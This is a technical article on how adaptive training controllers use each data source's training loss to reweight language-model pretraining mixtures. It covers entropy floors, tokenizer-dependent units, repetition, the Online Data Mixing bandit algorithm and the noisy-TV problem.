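# Training loss per data source as a signal for adaptive training: how controllers use it and where it misleads

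## Background: what the loss of a data source measures and how a training run can act on it

The training loss of a data source is the average error a language model makes when it predicts text from that source. Developers usually train a model on several sources at once, such as web pages, program code and scientific papers, and they can record the loss on each source separately during training. In some training systems, an automatic rule called the *controller* uses these losses during the run to change how much text the model gets from each source, or how strongly the errors on each source count. This signal takes almost no extra computation, because training computes the losses anyway. But a source can have a high loss either because the model has much left to learn from it or because the text is inherently unpredictable.

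### From one token to a loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Take the fragment "she put the keys on the". If the model gives "table" a probability of 0.25, and "table" is indeed the next token, the loss on that token is

$$-\ln 0.25 = 1.39 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.9 would have cost only 0.11 nats, and a probability of 0.01 would have cost 4.61. The average of these penalties over many tokens is the *cross-entropy loss*, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to bring it down.

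*Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here that gives 4, so on this token the model did as well as someone guessing evenly among four candidates. A loss of 2.80 corresponds to a perplexity of about 16.

Developers can compute the loss on the training text or on held-out text, which they keep out of training. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that training corpora are often so large that the model trains on each passage only once or a few times, which makes the two losses almost equal. A controller can therefore often use the loss from the training batches in place of the held-out loss. This substitution becomes less accurate as a small source is repeated.

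### Sources and mixtures

A source is a named group of training text. A mixture gives each source a sampling weight, which is the share of training data that the run draws from it, and the weights add up to one. These shares can be uneven. According to *DataFlex* (2026), two web crawls supply 54.1% and 28.7% of the text in SlimPajama, a public training corpus. The rest comes from GitHub code (4.2%), books (3.7%), scientific papers (3.4%), Wikipedia (3.1%) and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (2.8%).

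A run that samples in these proportions uses the *natural mixture*. Under a *uniform mixture*, each of the seven sources would get 14.3%. The web crawls would fall from 83% of training to 29%, and the run would go through Stack Exchange about five times as often as under the natural mixture. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* that proportional sampling keeps the repetition of any single source as low as the budget allows.

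In this formulation, the best mixture is the one whose finished model has the lowest held-out loss. Finding it takes a great deal of compute, because judging a single candidate exactly requires a whole training run. Most methods in the field try to avoid that computation, and reading the losses of a run already under way is among those that add the least.

### The two parts of a loss

Let $p(w)$ be the true probability that token $w$ comes next, meaning how often writers would continue the text that way, and let $q(w)$ be the model's probability. The expected loss is the average of $\ln(1/q(w))$ over tokens that follow $p$. Since $1/q$ equals $1/p$ times $p/q$, the logarithm splits into a sum:

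$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\ln \frac{1}{q(w)}\right]}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\ln \frac{1}{p(w)}\right]}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\right]}_{\text{divergence of the model from the text}}$$

The entropy depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives loss as exactly entropy plus divergence for any model, with the entropy as the loss of the best possible predictor. The entropy is therefore each source's *entropy floor*, and the current loss minus this floor is the *reducible loss*.

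The same loss can occur when a model has much left to learn and when it has nothing left to learn. Arora and Goyal use an old test sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and ask who "they" are. A human reader is certain, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives councilmen and demonstrators equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it divergence, the part of the loss that learning could remove. On a transcript of fair coin tosses, even the best possible predictor has a loss of 0.69 nats per toss, all of it entropy. If the coin is loaded and lands heads nine times in ten, a model that still predicts fifty-fifty also has a loss of 0.69, of which a little under half is entropy. Arora and Goyal conclude that no one can compute the divergence from the corpus alone, because the calculation requires the entropy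 of the text, which in their view means asking humans.

Researchers instead estimate the floor by fitting curves. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on this method, describes loss as a constant plus a power law that shrinks as models grow, and the constant can be taken as an estimate of the floor. The estimates varied widely with the kind of data, with 3.12 nats per token for images of 8 by 8 pixels and 0.28 for generated mathematics problems. The mathematics figure was uncertain, because a fit against computing power instead of model size gave 0.14. The team suspected that one of its training settings caused the difference. It could not get a meaningful estimate for ordinary language.

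A later fit, from 2022, to the Chinchilla models of the company DeepMind did yield a floor for language. Arora and Goyal quote it as

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

with $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens the formula gives a loss of about 1.86, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Most of what the training log records, in other words, is a constant that the run cannot touch. Arora and Goyal use this to explain why tenfold more data can move the loss by a seemingly trivial amount and still change a model's behaviour noticeably: they argue that its mistakes on tasks sit in the small reducible part.

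Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, treat the entropy of the next token as a function of how many preceding tokens the predictor can use. This entropy falls as the context grows, so the same text has a lower loss floor for a model with a longer context. Counting cannot give these entropies because the number of possible contexts grows too quickly with their length. The team therefore trained models on increasing amounts of data and used each model's loss as an upper bound on the entropy. The bounds levelled off for short contexts but less so for long ones. Estimating how far the floor lies below these bounds still requires extrapolation.

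### An invented example with three sources

The numbers below are made up and are in nats per token. Nobody running a real training job would know the floors.

| Source | Current loss | Entropy floor | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.80 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Code | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Log files full of random identifiers | 5.00 | 4.95 | 0.05 |

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, expect real data from diverse sources such as a web crawl to have a higher loss floor than code and mathematics, which are more predictable. The web text and code in the example follow the same order. The model has already learned the log files' format, timestamps and recurring phrases, and what remains is mostly randomly generated strings, which are as unpredictable as coin tosses.

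The log files have the highest loss and code has the lowest. Web text has the most reducible loss, followed closely by code, and the log files have almost none. A real run provides only the loss, so the designer of a controller has to estimate the reducible loss from it.

### A controller in four steps

1. Measure. The controller averages the loss on each source over recent training batches, or over held-out text from that source.
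2. Estimate what is left to learn. Jiang and colleagues fit a falling curve with its own floor to each source's loss while the model trains, and refit it as new readings arrive. Other designs use the loss as it stands, its distance from another model's loss, or the speed at which it falls.
3. Set weights. A controller that made sampling weights proportional to the reducible losses in the table would draw 53% of the data from web text, 42% from code and 5% from the log files.
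4. Train on. The model trains under the new weights for a while, and the controller measures again.

The last step completes a feedback loop. The new weights change the model and therefore its next losses, so from then on the losses the controller uses depend partly on the weights it set earlier.

The weights can also apply to the losses instead of to sampling. When code gets a larger share of the mixture, the model sees more code and errors on code have more influence on its parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these two effects in *Beyond Data Schedule*. Their controller, LARE, does not change the mixture. It multiplies each source's loss by a *loss coefficient* before the model's parameters are updated. The coefficient is inversely proportional to the square root of the source's recent average loss. With the invented numbers, code would count about twice as strongly as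 the log files.

LARE thus turns down sources with high losses, where many other rules would turn them up. It also does not estimate what is left to learn. Li and colleagues derive the rule from a simplified classification problem with randomly wrong labels. In that problem, a higher final loss goes along with noisier updates, so they treat a high loss as a sign of noise to be damped. Since sensible designs can respond to the same loss in opposite directions, the loss alone is not enough to determine whether a controller should turn a source up or down.

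### The alternative: a mixture fixed in advance

The usual alternative to a controller is a fixed mixture that developers choose before the run. They may use the natural or the uniform mixture, which require no computation. They may also train small *trial models* first and use the resulting mixture weights for the large model. DoReMi, the best-known method of this kind, gives more weight to sources on which the trial model's loss exceeds that of a reference model. Chen and colleagues still regard the natural and uniform mixtures as strong baselines that are predictable and take little compute. With a fixed mixture, developers know before training starts how many tokens of each source the model will have seen by the end.

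One argument for a controller is that it uses less compute than trial models. Jiang and colleagues report that theirs added less than 0.4% to the running time of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and they cite an estimate of 760 hours of graphics-processor time for one round of DoReMi's trial-model training. Weights found with trial models also become outdated, because developers keep adding, removing, splitting and revising sources while they build a model. *Olmix*, a 2026 project at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, addresses this problem by reusing past mixtures instead of using a controller. Over a sequence of five such changes, it matched a full recomputation after each one with 74% less compute.

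The other argument is that the best mixture may change during training. For example, Chen and colleagues say that code and mathematics can speed up learning when data is scarce but help less as the volume grows, while diverse web text becomes more valuable. If that is right, any constant mixture is wrong for part of the run. Developers can change the mixture with a controller or plan the changes in advance, and *RegMix-D* (2026) supports both approaches. It fits a regression model to the loss curves of small trial models to predict how losses develop under different mixtures. In one mode, it produces the whole schedule before the main run begins. In the other, the only one that is a controller in the sense used here, it adapts the mixture to the losses observed during the run.

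### What a controller takes for granted

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even if a source's loss tracks learning well when developers only monitor it, it may stop doing so once a controller uses it to adjust training.

Steering by loss makes sense only under five assumptions, and a run can violate each of them without any error message.

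1. The readings are comparable. A loss per token depends on how the software cuts text into tokens, and Arora and Goyal note that even the fitted floor of 1.61 depends on it.
2. A high loss shows room to learn. The log files in the table are the counterexample.
3. A falling loss shows learning. If the run repeats the log files often enough, the model can memorise the identifiers, and its training loss on them can sink below 4.95 with no benefit for any other text.
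4. A source's own data is what lowers its loss. Jiang and colleagues imagine a source whose loss drops quickly although the run has hardly sampled it; the credit then belongs to what the model learned from other sources.
5. A lower loss brings the abilities that developers want. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks. The relation can fail near the floor as well: when Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify pictures, larger models kept getting better at it even where the original prediction loss had almost stopped falling.

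## Measuring each source's loss so that the readings can be compared

Two teams could train the same model on the same data and still log different losses for the same source. One might average over the training batches and divide by tokens, while the other runs the model on held-out text and divides by bytes. Either measure works for tracking one source over time. But a controller compares sources with each other, and it will adjust the mixture in response to differences caused by the logging code as readily as to differences in what the model has learned.

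### Training batches or held-out text

Measuring loss on training batches takes little extra computation, since the controller only has to sort existing losses by source. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (Albalak, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this for a model with 1 billion parameters and reported that it added 0.000007% to the running time. Measuring loss on held-out text needs a separate pass through the model, which takes roughly a third of the computation of training on the same text.

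Held-out text gives steadier readings than training batches. Some documents are harder to predict than others, so a training reading rises or falls depending on which documents are in the batch. A held-out set contains the same documents every time, so most of this variation cancels when the controller compares one reading with the next. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the held-out set of 18,523 documents from the training of the open model OLMo 3. These documents come from web pages, books, code, scientific papers and other collections.

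### Repetition and memorisation

A source's training loss and held-out loss stay close only while the model is training on text it hasn't seen before. Once the run repeats a small source, the training loss keeps falling because the model memorises the text, while the held-out loss may stall or rise.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of repeated data in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, 90% of these were unique and 10% came from a small subset that was repeated, such as 1% of the token budget ten times or 0.01% a thousand times. A few repeats did little harm, and so did very many, but intermediate numbers did a lot. When a model with 800 million parameters saw 0.1% of the data a hundred times, its held-out loss rose to about that of a model half its size. The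 damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, and the team proposed this as a practical warning sign. A controller that uses falling loss as its measure of learning would count the same reading as progress.

A common rule of thumb allows about four passes over the same data. It comes from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that up to that point, repeated data gave nearly the same loss as an equal number of fresh tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates the loss added by further repetition. It fits a loss curve to runs that used each token once, predicts the loss of repeated runs as if all their tokens were fresh, and subtracts that prediction from their actual loss. The difference grew faster than linearly with the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models and smaller sets of unique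 text.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, object that the 2023 result does not distinguish between kinds of text. In each run, they combined unrepeated web text with one specialised source. The unique text from that source equalled 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the token budget, and they trained on it for one to seven passes. They increased the token budget in proportion to model size. Held-out loss was lowest after 5 to 6 passes for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text.

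In those runs, extra passes also displaced web text, so the team ran a second comparison in which the source kept a fixed share of training and more passes meant less unique text. Going from one pass to four barely hurt results on mathematics, but results on Wikipedia became clearly worse after two. The limit also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. When the team began lowering it earlier in the run, overfitting set in after fewer passes. A cap of four passes is therefore a rough default at best.

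The best number of passes over a source correlated strongly with the source's lowest held-out loss (−0.944), less with model size (0.400), and hardly at all with the amount of unique text (0.018). The first correlation is uncertain because it is based on only four sources and on loss per token, which depends on the tokenizer. If it holds, it is a problem for controllers that sample more from high-loss sources, since those sources would tolerate repetition least.

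The effect of repeating data also depends on architecture. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of a larger network. Held-out loss began to worsen at about eight passes over the data in the dense models and about four in the mixture-of-experts models. At very high repetition, the training loss of the smallest dense model fell below 0.01 nats. In mixtures of repeated code or scientific papers with fresh web text, the damage stayed mostly within the repeated source, and the loss on web text rose only if that source made up at least half of training. The average loss over all sources can therefore look good while the loss on a small source gets worse.

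Jha and colleagues found nearly the same pattern for every kind of text, but they tested only 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes. That grid is too coarse to separate an optimum of three passes from one of five, so their result may still be consistent with the differences between mathematics and Wikipedia.

Training loss is a reasonable signal until the run has finished its first pass through a source. After that, the controller needs held-out loss, and the gap between training and held-out loss is a sign of memorisation. Fine-tuning, the later and shorter training on selected examples, often makes several passes over its data. Zhang (2026), in *DomainPilot*, describes a staircase pattern in fine-tuning, where the loss drops at the start of each new pass, and notes that these drops make it harder to distinguish generalising from memorising.

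### Per token or per byte

Suppose one tokenizer cuts 1,200 bytes of program code into 400 tokens, which a model predicts at a loss of 1.20 nats each, or 480 nats in total. Another tokenizer merges runs of spaces and cuts the same code into 300 tokens. A model that predicts the code equally well still has a total loss of 480 nats, but its loss per token is 1.60 nats.

The standard remedy is to divide by bytes, which belong to the text and not to the tokenizer:

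$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{loss per token in nats}}{\ln 2}$$

Dividing by ln 2 turns nats into bits. Both tokenizers now give 0.58 bits per byte.

*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports losses for several text notations that chemists can use to write the same molecule. SELFIES had the lowest loss per token, but it needed about 155 tokens per molecule, compared with 47 for SMILES, so its loss per molecule was higher.

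The problem remains even though a training run normally keeps one tokenizer throughout, because the same tokenizer splits some sources into shorter tokens than others. The table below combines the losses from the earlier invented example with invented token lengths. The last column is for an untrained model that gives each of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability.

| Source | Nats per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte | Bits per byte, untrained |
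|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.80 | 4.4 | 0.92 | 3.5 |
| Code | 1.20 | 3.0 | 0.58 | 5.2 |
| Log files | 5.00 | 2.0 | 3.61 | 7.8 |

The loss on web text is 2.3 times the loss on code when measured per token, but only 1.6 times when measured per byte. A controller that sets weights by the level of the loss would therefore choose different mixtures depending on the unit. But converting from tokens to bytes multiplies all readings from one source by the same factor, so the choice of unit doesn't affect a rule that uses only the percentage change in each source's loss.

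The choice of tokenizer affects bits per byte too. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) demonstrates this with untrained models. An untrained model's loss per token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size on any text, but its bits per byte also depend on how many tokens the text needs. The vocabulary size that gave the lowest bits per byte was about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for a Hindi corpus and 117,000 for a Russian one. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, both with vocabularies of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text.

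The table shows the same effect across sources. The untrained model's loss is 10.8 nats per token on all three, but its loss per byte is more than twice as high on the log files as on web text, only because the tokenizer produces more tokens per byte on the log files. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models get the same score whichever tokenizer they use.

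They also compared 85 trained models that had the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers. On each of four benchmarks, bits per byte on the benchmark's own text accounted for less than a tenth of the variance in scores. Noise explains some of this weak relation, because the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would across repeated runs of one model. Still, a team should not reuse one tokenizer's loss thresholds or floors with another. The same caution applies to source weights, since Albalak and colleagues found that DoReMi's published weights did not transfer to their tokenizer.

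### Which tokens count

The average loss should exclude some tokens, such as the padding that brings short sequences to a common length. In fine-tuning on conversations, developers often mask the user's prompt as well and train only on the reply. Suppose half the tokens in a chat source are fixed formatting with a loss of 0.02, and the other half are replies with a loss of 2.00. The source then has a loss of 1.01 with the formatting and 2.00 without it. The controller has to apply the same mask to training and held-out text, or the gap between their losses will not measure memorisation.

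A token's loss also depends on its position in the document. Early tokens have little context before them, so a source of short documents tends to have a higher loss than a source of long ones.

Training software often packs several short documents into one sequence, so a sequence's mean loss can mix sources. Albalak and colleagues avoid this by drawing each *micro-batch*, the portion of a batch that one processor handles, from a single source. They suspect that the lack of variety within micro-batches made their model worse early in training. Zhang instead labels every token with its source during preprocessing. For each source, the software adds up the losses and counts the tokens across all processors, then divides the total loss by the total count. If one processor holds 1,000 chat tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another holds ten with a mean of 5.0, the average of the two means is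 3.50, but the correct mean over all 1,010 tokens is 2.03. Zhang's monitoring slowed training by less than 1%.

### How long to average

Albalak and colleagues trained on batches of 480 sequences, with 1,024 tokens in each. Suppose a source supplies 1% of such a batch, or 4.8 sequences on average, and the losses of its individual sequences have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's mean and the true mean, is then

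$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{4.8}} \approx 0.23 \text{ nats.}$$

In the invented example, the reducible losses of web text and code differ by only 0.10 nats. One reading of a source this small is too noisy to detect a difference of that size or the early stages of memorisation. A standard error of 0.005 requires (0.5/0.005)² = 10,000 sequences from the source, which takes about 2,100 steps, or about a billion tokens of training across all sources.

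The model keeps changing while the loss is being averaged. If the source had 0.50 nats of reducible loss at step 10,000, and this loss shrinks in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −0.3, it would be about 0.47 nats after another 2,100 steps. The average over those steps describes the model roughly as it was halfway through, so it is about 0.013 nats too high for the current model. That error is more than twice the standard error that the long average was meant to achieve. By step 50,000 the reducible loss would be about 0.31 nats and would fall by only 0.004 over the next 2,100 steps, so a controller can use longer averages late in a run.

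The error also varies between sources. A web crawl that fills 54% of the batch supplies 259 sequences per step, which gives a standard error of 0.03. If the controller cuts a source's weight, its later readings of that source become noisier. A source with a weight of 0.1% is missing from most batches. A controller that acts on single readings passes this noise on to the mixture weights, which can start to oscillate.

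Online Data Mixing, Albalak and colleagues' controller, uses a moving average in which each new reading replaces a fixed fraction of the old value. If that fraction is a tenth, the result is about as precise as a plain average of 19 readings, and the standard error in the example drops from 0.23 to 0.05. The controller also keeps the weights fixed for the first 1% of steps, when losses vary most.

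Jiang and colleagues handle the conflict between noise and delay better by fitting a curve to each source's loss. The curve uses many past readings but accounts for the loss falling between them. They concede that it may predict poorly far ahead, for example because the learning rate changes, but the controller soon refits it, so it only has to be accurate over a short stretch of training.

### How finely to divide the sources

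Splitting a source into four equal parts doubles the standard error of each part's reading, because each has a quarter of the sequences. Smaller sources also run out of fresh text sooner. In a talk published by the data company Snorkel AI, Mayee Chen, who worked on Olmix, describes a web corpus divided into 24 topics. The method's proposed share for software development ranged from under 10% to around 35%, depending on how many repeats of the text it allowed.

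But a coarse source can hide mislabelled data that distorts its loss. If a tenth of the tokens labelled as code in the invented example came from the log files, the source's loss would be 1.58 instead of 1.20. The model would seem to have more to learn from the source, although the reducible loss would be slightly lower, at 0.37 instead of 0.40.

At the other extreme, a training system can use the loss of each individual sample. Zhang argues against this because a high sample loss can have at least four causes, which the loss alone can't distinguish. The text may be new and valuable to the model, corrupted, from a difficult field, or so short that its average loss is unstable. Zhang's remedy is to average over thousands of tokens from the same source. This evens out the effect of short texts and isolated bad samples, but not noise that runs through a whole source, as in the log files.

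*DomainPilot* itself uses source losses to revise a mixture for fine-tuning. It fits the curve $L(D) = aD^{-\alpha} + b$ to each source, where $D$ is the number of training steps, $b$ the estimated floor and $\alpha$ the speed of convergence. Each source's new share is then proportional to

$$\text{old share} \times \frac{b\,(L - b)}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the source's current loss. High floors, slow convergence and a large reducible loss all raise the share. The factor $b$ is questionable, because it rewards exactly the part of the loss that training can't remove.

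Zhang tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B. The revised mixture had 25% more data on using software tools and 15% more on software engineering. Scores rose from 54.5 to 58.1 on a tool-use benchmark, from 23.2 to 27.0 on code generation, from 69.8 to 71.8 on general knowledge and from 41.1 to 42.9 on competition mathematics. Except on the tool-use benchmark, these scores were still below those in Qwen's own technical report. Zhang has not yet run a planned second stage, which would model how sources affect each other.

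The fitted curves provide little evidence that using the loss signal caused these gains. They explained between 18% and 64% of the variation in the losses. For four of the five sources with published fits, the coefficient $a$ was below one ten-billionth, so the curve is practically flat and its convergence speed is meaningless. Yet the developers gave slow convergence as their reason for adding the tool-use data. More code and tool data might have raised the code and tool scores regardless of why the developers added it, and the experiment included no mixture that changed those shares without using the losses.

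## Using the loss itself as the signal

The simplest signal a controller can use is each source's current training loss, which requires no reference model and no estimate of the lowest loss the model could reach on that source. Online Data Mixing (Albalak et al.) uses this signal and samples a source more often when its loss is high. Developers of later controllers often use Online Data Mixing as a baseline.

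### Sources as the arms of a bandit

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and learns about a machine only by playing it. On each turn, the gambler chooses between the machine that has paid best so far and one that might turn out to be better. Online Data Mixing treats each data source as a machine, or *arm*. Drawing a batch from a source is a play, and the payout is the model's loss on that batch.

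Albalak and colleagues adapt Exp3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation"), a standard bandit algorithm. With $K$ sources, training step $t$ goes as follows.

1. Set the exploration rate, the minimum probability that every source keeps however low its loss:

$$\varepsilon_t = \min\left\{\frac{1}{K}, \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{K t}}\right\}$$

2. Turn the estimated reward $\hat R_i$ of each source into a sampling weight:

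$$\pi_i = (1 - K\varepsilon_t)\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon_{t-1}\hat R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\varepsilon_{t-1}\hat R_j}} + \varepsilon_t$$

3. Choose a source at random with these weights, draw a micro-batch from it, and repeat until there are eight micro-batches. Update the model on all of them, and add up the losses of each source's micro-batches to get $L_i$.
4. For each source that came up in this step, update the estimate, where $\alpha$ sets how much of the old value survives:

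$$\hat R_i \leftarrow \alpha \hat R_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{L_i}{\pi_i}$$

With 22 sources, the exploration terms add up to 26% of the sampling at step 1,000 and 2.6% at step 100,000. The controller therefore samples widely at first and relies more on its estimates later. It starts doing this only after the warm-up, which takes up the first 1% of steps.

The moving average in step 4 is the main departure from Exp3, which keeps a running total of all past rewards. A running total suits slot machines whose old payouts are as informative as new ones. But a model's loss from 50,000 steps ago is a poor guide to its loss today, so Albalak and colleagues gradually reduce the weight of old readings.

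### High loss as information to gain

The team bases this reward on the principle that the best training data provides the most information. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and so how much information it can expect to gain from seeing that token. A controller that favours sources with high perplexity should then select the most informative data.

The premise is correct in the information-theoretic sense. Seeing the result of a fair coin toss provides 0.69 nats of information, but that information doesn't help predict the next toss. Training is useful when it improves predictions on text the model hasn't seen, and only the reducible part of the loss leaves room for that. The argument treats the whole loss as reducible.

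In the invented example from the background section, if each source's sampling weight is proportional to *e* raised to its loss, the log files, at 5.00 nats, get 88% of the training data, web text gets 10% and code gets 2%. Weights proportional to reducible loss gave the log files 5%, web text 53% and code 42%. This rule is much cruder than Online Data Mixing, which scales its estimates and adds exploration, but it shows the effect of rewarding high loss alone.

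Raw loss is also uninformative at the start of training. An untrained model has the same loss, 10.8 nats, on all three sources, so raw loss gives the controller no basis for favoring one. Yet the reducible loss is 10.0 nats on code, 8.5 on web text and 5.9 on the log files. As the model learns, the loss falls furthest on code, so the controller shifts training away from the source that started with the most reducible loss.

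Ranking sources by loss works when they have about the same floor, because differences in loss then reflect differences in reducible loss. Web pages from different years might come close to this. Web text, code and mathematics have different floors, so Jiang and colleagues object that Online Data Mixing may give too little weight to code and mathematics, whose floors are low.

### The noisy-TV problem

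Researchers studying curiosity in reinforcement learning met the same difficulty much earlier. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, by rewarding it for what it achieves. Where such rewards are rare, researchers can add a curiosity reward equal to the size of the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and adds that problems with random environments soon appeared. The standard thought experiment is a television showing white noise. The agent stays in front of the screen because it can never learn to predict the picture and so keeps receiving the reward.

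The curiosity reward has the same mathematical form as a language model's loss. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) define it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened, although in practice they use a squared error. They point out that even with a perfect model, the expected reward would equal the entropy of the outcome. An agent that maximises this reward will seek out the outcomes with the highest entropy.

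They then tested the effect of a television in a maze of nine rooms, where agents got a reward for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. Without the television, agents that lacked curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. When the team added the television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

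In the same study, the team saw no such trap in 48 Atari games. One version of the curious agent scored more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of them, without ever receiving those points as a reward. Prediction error is still a decent guide where little of the environment is random. By analogy, how much damage a loss-based controller does should depend heavily on whether the corpus contains anything like the log files.

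*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures this problem in a more controlled setting, a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells show fixed patterns, and the other half show a new random pattern at every visit. Even a perfect predictor has an error of about 7.07 on the random half. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error had an average error of 7.11 on the fixed half, so it had learned almost nothing about the cells it could have learned to predict.

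*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of high prediction error: too little training data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and an optimiser that fails to find a good solution. Only the first makes the error a useful guide for exploration. The third also occurs in language modelling. A small model may have a high loss on mathematical proofs that a larger one could predict, and training on more proofs would not help the small model much.

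One remedy from this research is to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested such a reward on handwritten digits, and the reward dropped to zero after about 150 steps for both predictable and random sequences. LARE, the controller of Li and colleagues, instead avoids the attraction to noise by giving high-loss sources less weight.

The analogy is imperfect because a text source is finite, whereas a television produces new noise forever. If a controller kept sampling the log files, the model would eventually memorise them. Their training loss would fall, the reward would fall with it, and the controller would switch to other sources. By then the model would have used much of its training, and some of its capacity, on random strings.

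### What the printed algorithm does with rare sources

The reward is therefore higher for unpredictable text, but two other details of the printed pseudocode tend to reduce how much of it the controller samples. The following calculations are inferred from that pseudocode; Albalak and colleagues do not report them.

The first detail is that step 4 divides by the sampling weight, as standard Exp3 does. According to the documentation of the software library banditpylib, playing an arm in Exp3 changes only that arm's weight, by an amount that depends on the reward divided by the probability of playing that arm. An arm with a probability of 2% gets fifty times its reward when it is played and nothing otherwise, so on average its total grows at the correct rate.

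This works for a running total because leaving the total unchanged is the same as adding zero. A zero would lower a moving average, so skipping the update changes the result. The printed algorithm skips the update for any source that was not sampled, so a rare source keeps its fiftyfold credit without the zeros that should offset it.

The table applies step 4 to the three invented sources, with sampling weights that make code rare. Each reading is the summed loss of a source's micro-batches in one step, divided by that source's sampling weight.

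| Source | Loss | Sampling weight | Steps in which it comes up | Average reading when it comes up | Average reading with zeros for missed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.80 | 78% | nearly all | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Log files | 5.00 | 20% | 83% | 48.1 | 40.0 |
| Code | 1.20 | 2% | 15% | 64.3 | 9.6 |

With the zeros included, the average readings are exactly eight times the losses, as they should be for eight micro-batches. Without them, code has the highest average although its loss is the lowest. Leaving out the zeros would have a larger effect in the Pile, the public corpus that the team used. Its published weights give the Enron emails 0.14% of training and the web crawl Pile-CC 18.1%. If the model had the same loss on both, the average reading for the emails would be about 70 times that for Pile-CC.

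The bias partly corrects itself, because a rare source's readings shrink as its weight rises. The sources therefore move towards equal shares, and no rare source dominates permanently.

The second detail is that the exploration rate also multiplies the estimates in the exponent of step 2. In Exp3 the running totals grow faster than the exploration rate shrinks, so the rule gradually concentrates on the arms with the highest rewards. A moving average doesn't keep growing, so its product with the shrinking rate tends to zero and the weights become equal whatever the losses are. The next table gives the approximate weights for the example if the losses stay constant and the estimates have settled.

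| Source | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| Code | 25% | 30% | 32% |
| Log files | 43% | 37% | 34% |

The figures in the log files never come near 88%, and by the end the controller hardly uses the loss. The released code (catalogued in Ecosyste.ms' *online-data-mixing*) may differ from the printed version, so the team's own runs may have gone differently.

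Later versions have kept the division. *AC-ODM* (Ma, Dang and Liao, 2025) uses the same kind of moving average, but its reward measures how well a source's gradient (the direction in which its text would change the model) agrees with the gradients of the other sources. The paper describes the division as a safeguard against a policy that samples only the sources that are already frequent. That is a real danger, but the division can overcorrect and favour rare sources too much.

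The overshoot is clearest in a later implementation in the toolkit DataFlex. According to OpenDCAI's *ODM Data Mixer* (2025), the software measures the loss on every source at each update, divides it by ten and then by the source's sampling weight, and adds the result to the source's running total. Because every update includes every source, there are no missing measurements for the division by sampling weight to correct. With the weights in the first table, the total for code would grow by 6.0 per update, the total for the log files by 2.5 and the total for web text by 0.36.

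### Results

Albalak and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from the Pile's 22 sources. They compared their controller, Online Data Mixing, with the Pile's own weights and with two sets of DoReMi weights, one of them recalculated for their tokenizer. Online Data Mixing reached the final validation perplexity of the next best method, the recalculated DoReMi weights, in 19% fewer steps, and its own final perplexity was 2.4% lower. It reached the final perplexity of the Pile's weights in 30% fewer steps and finished 4.8% lower.

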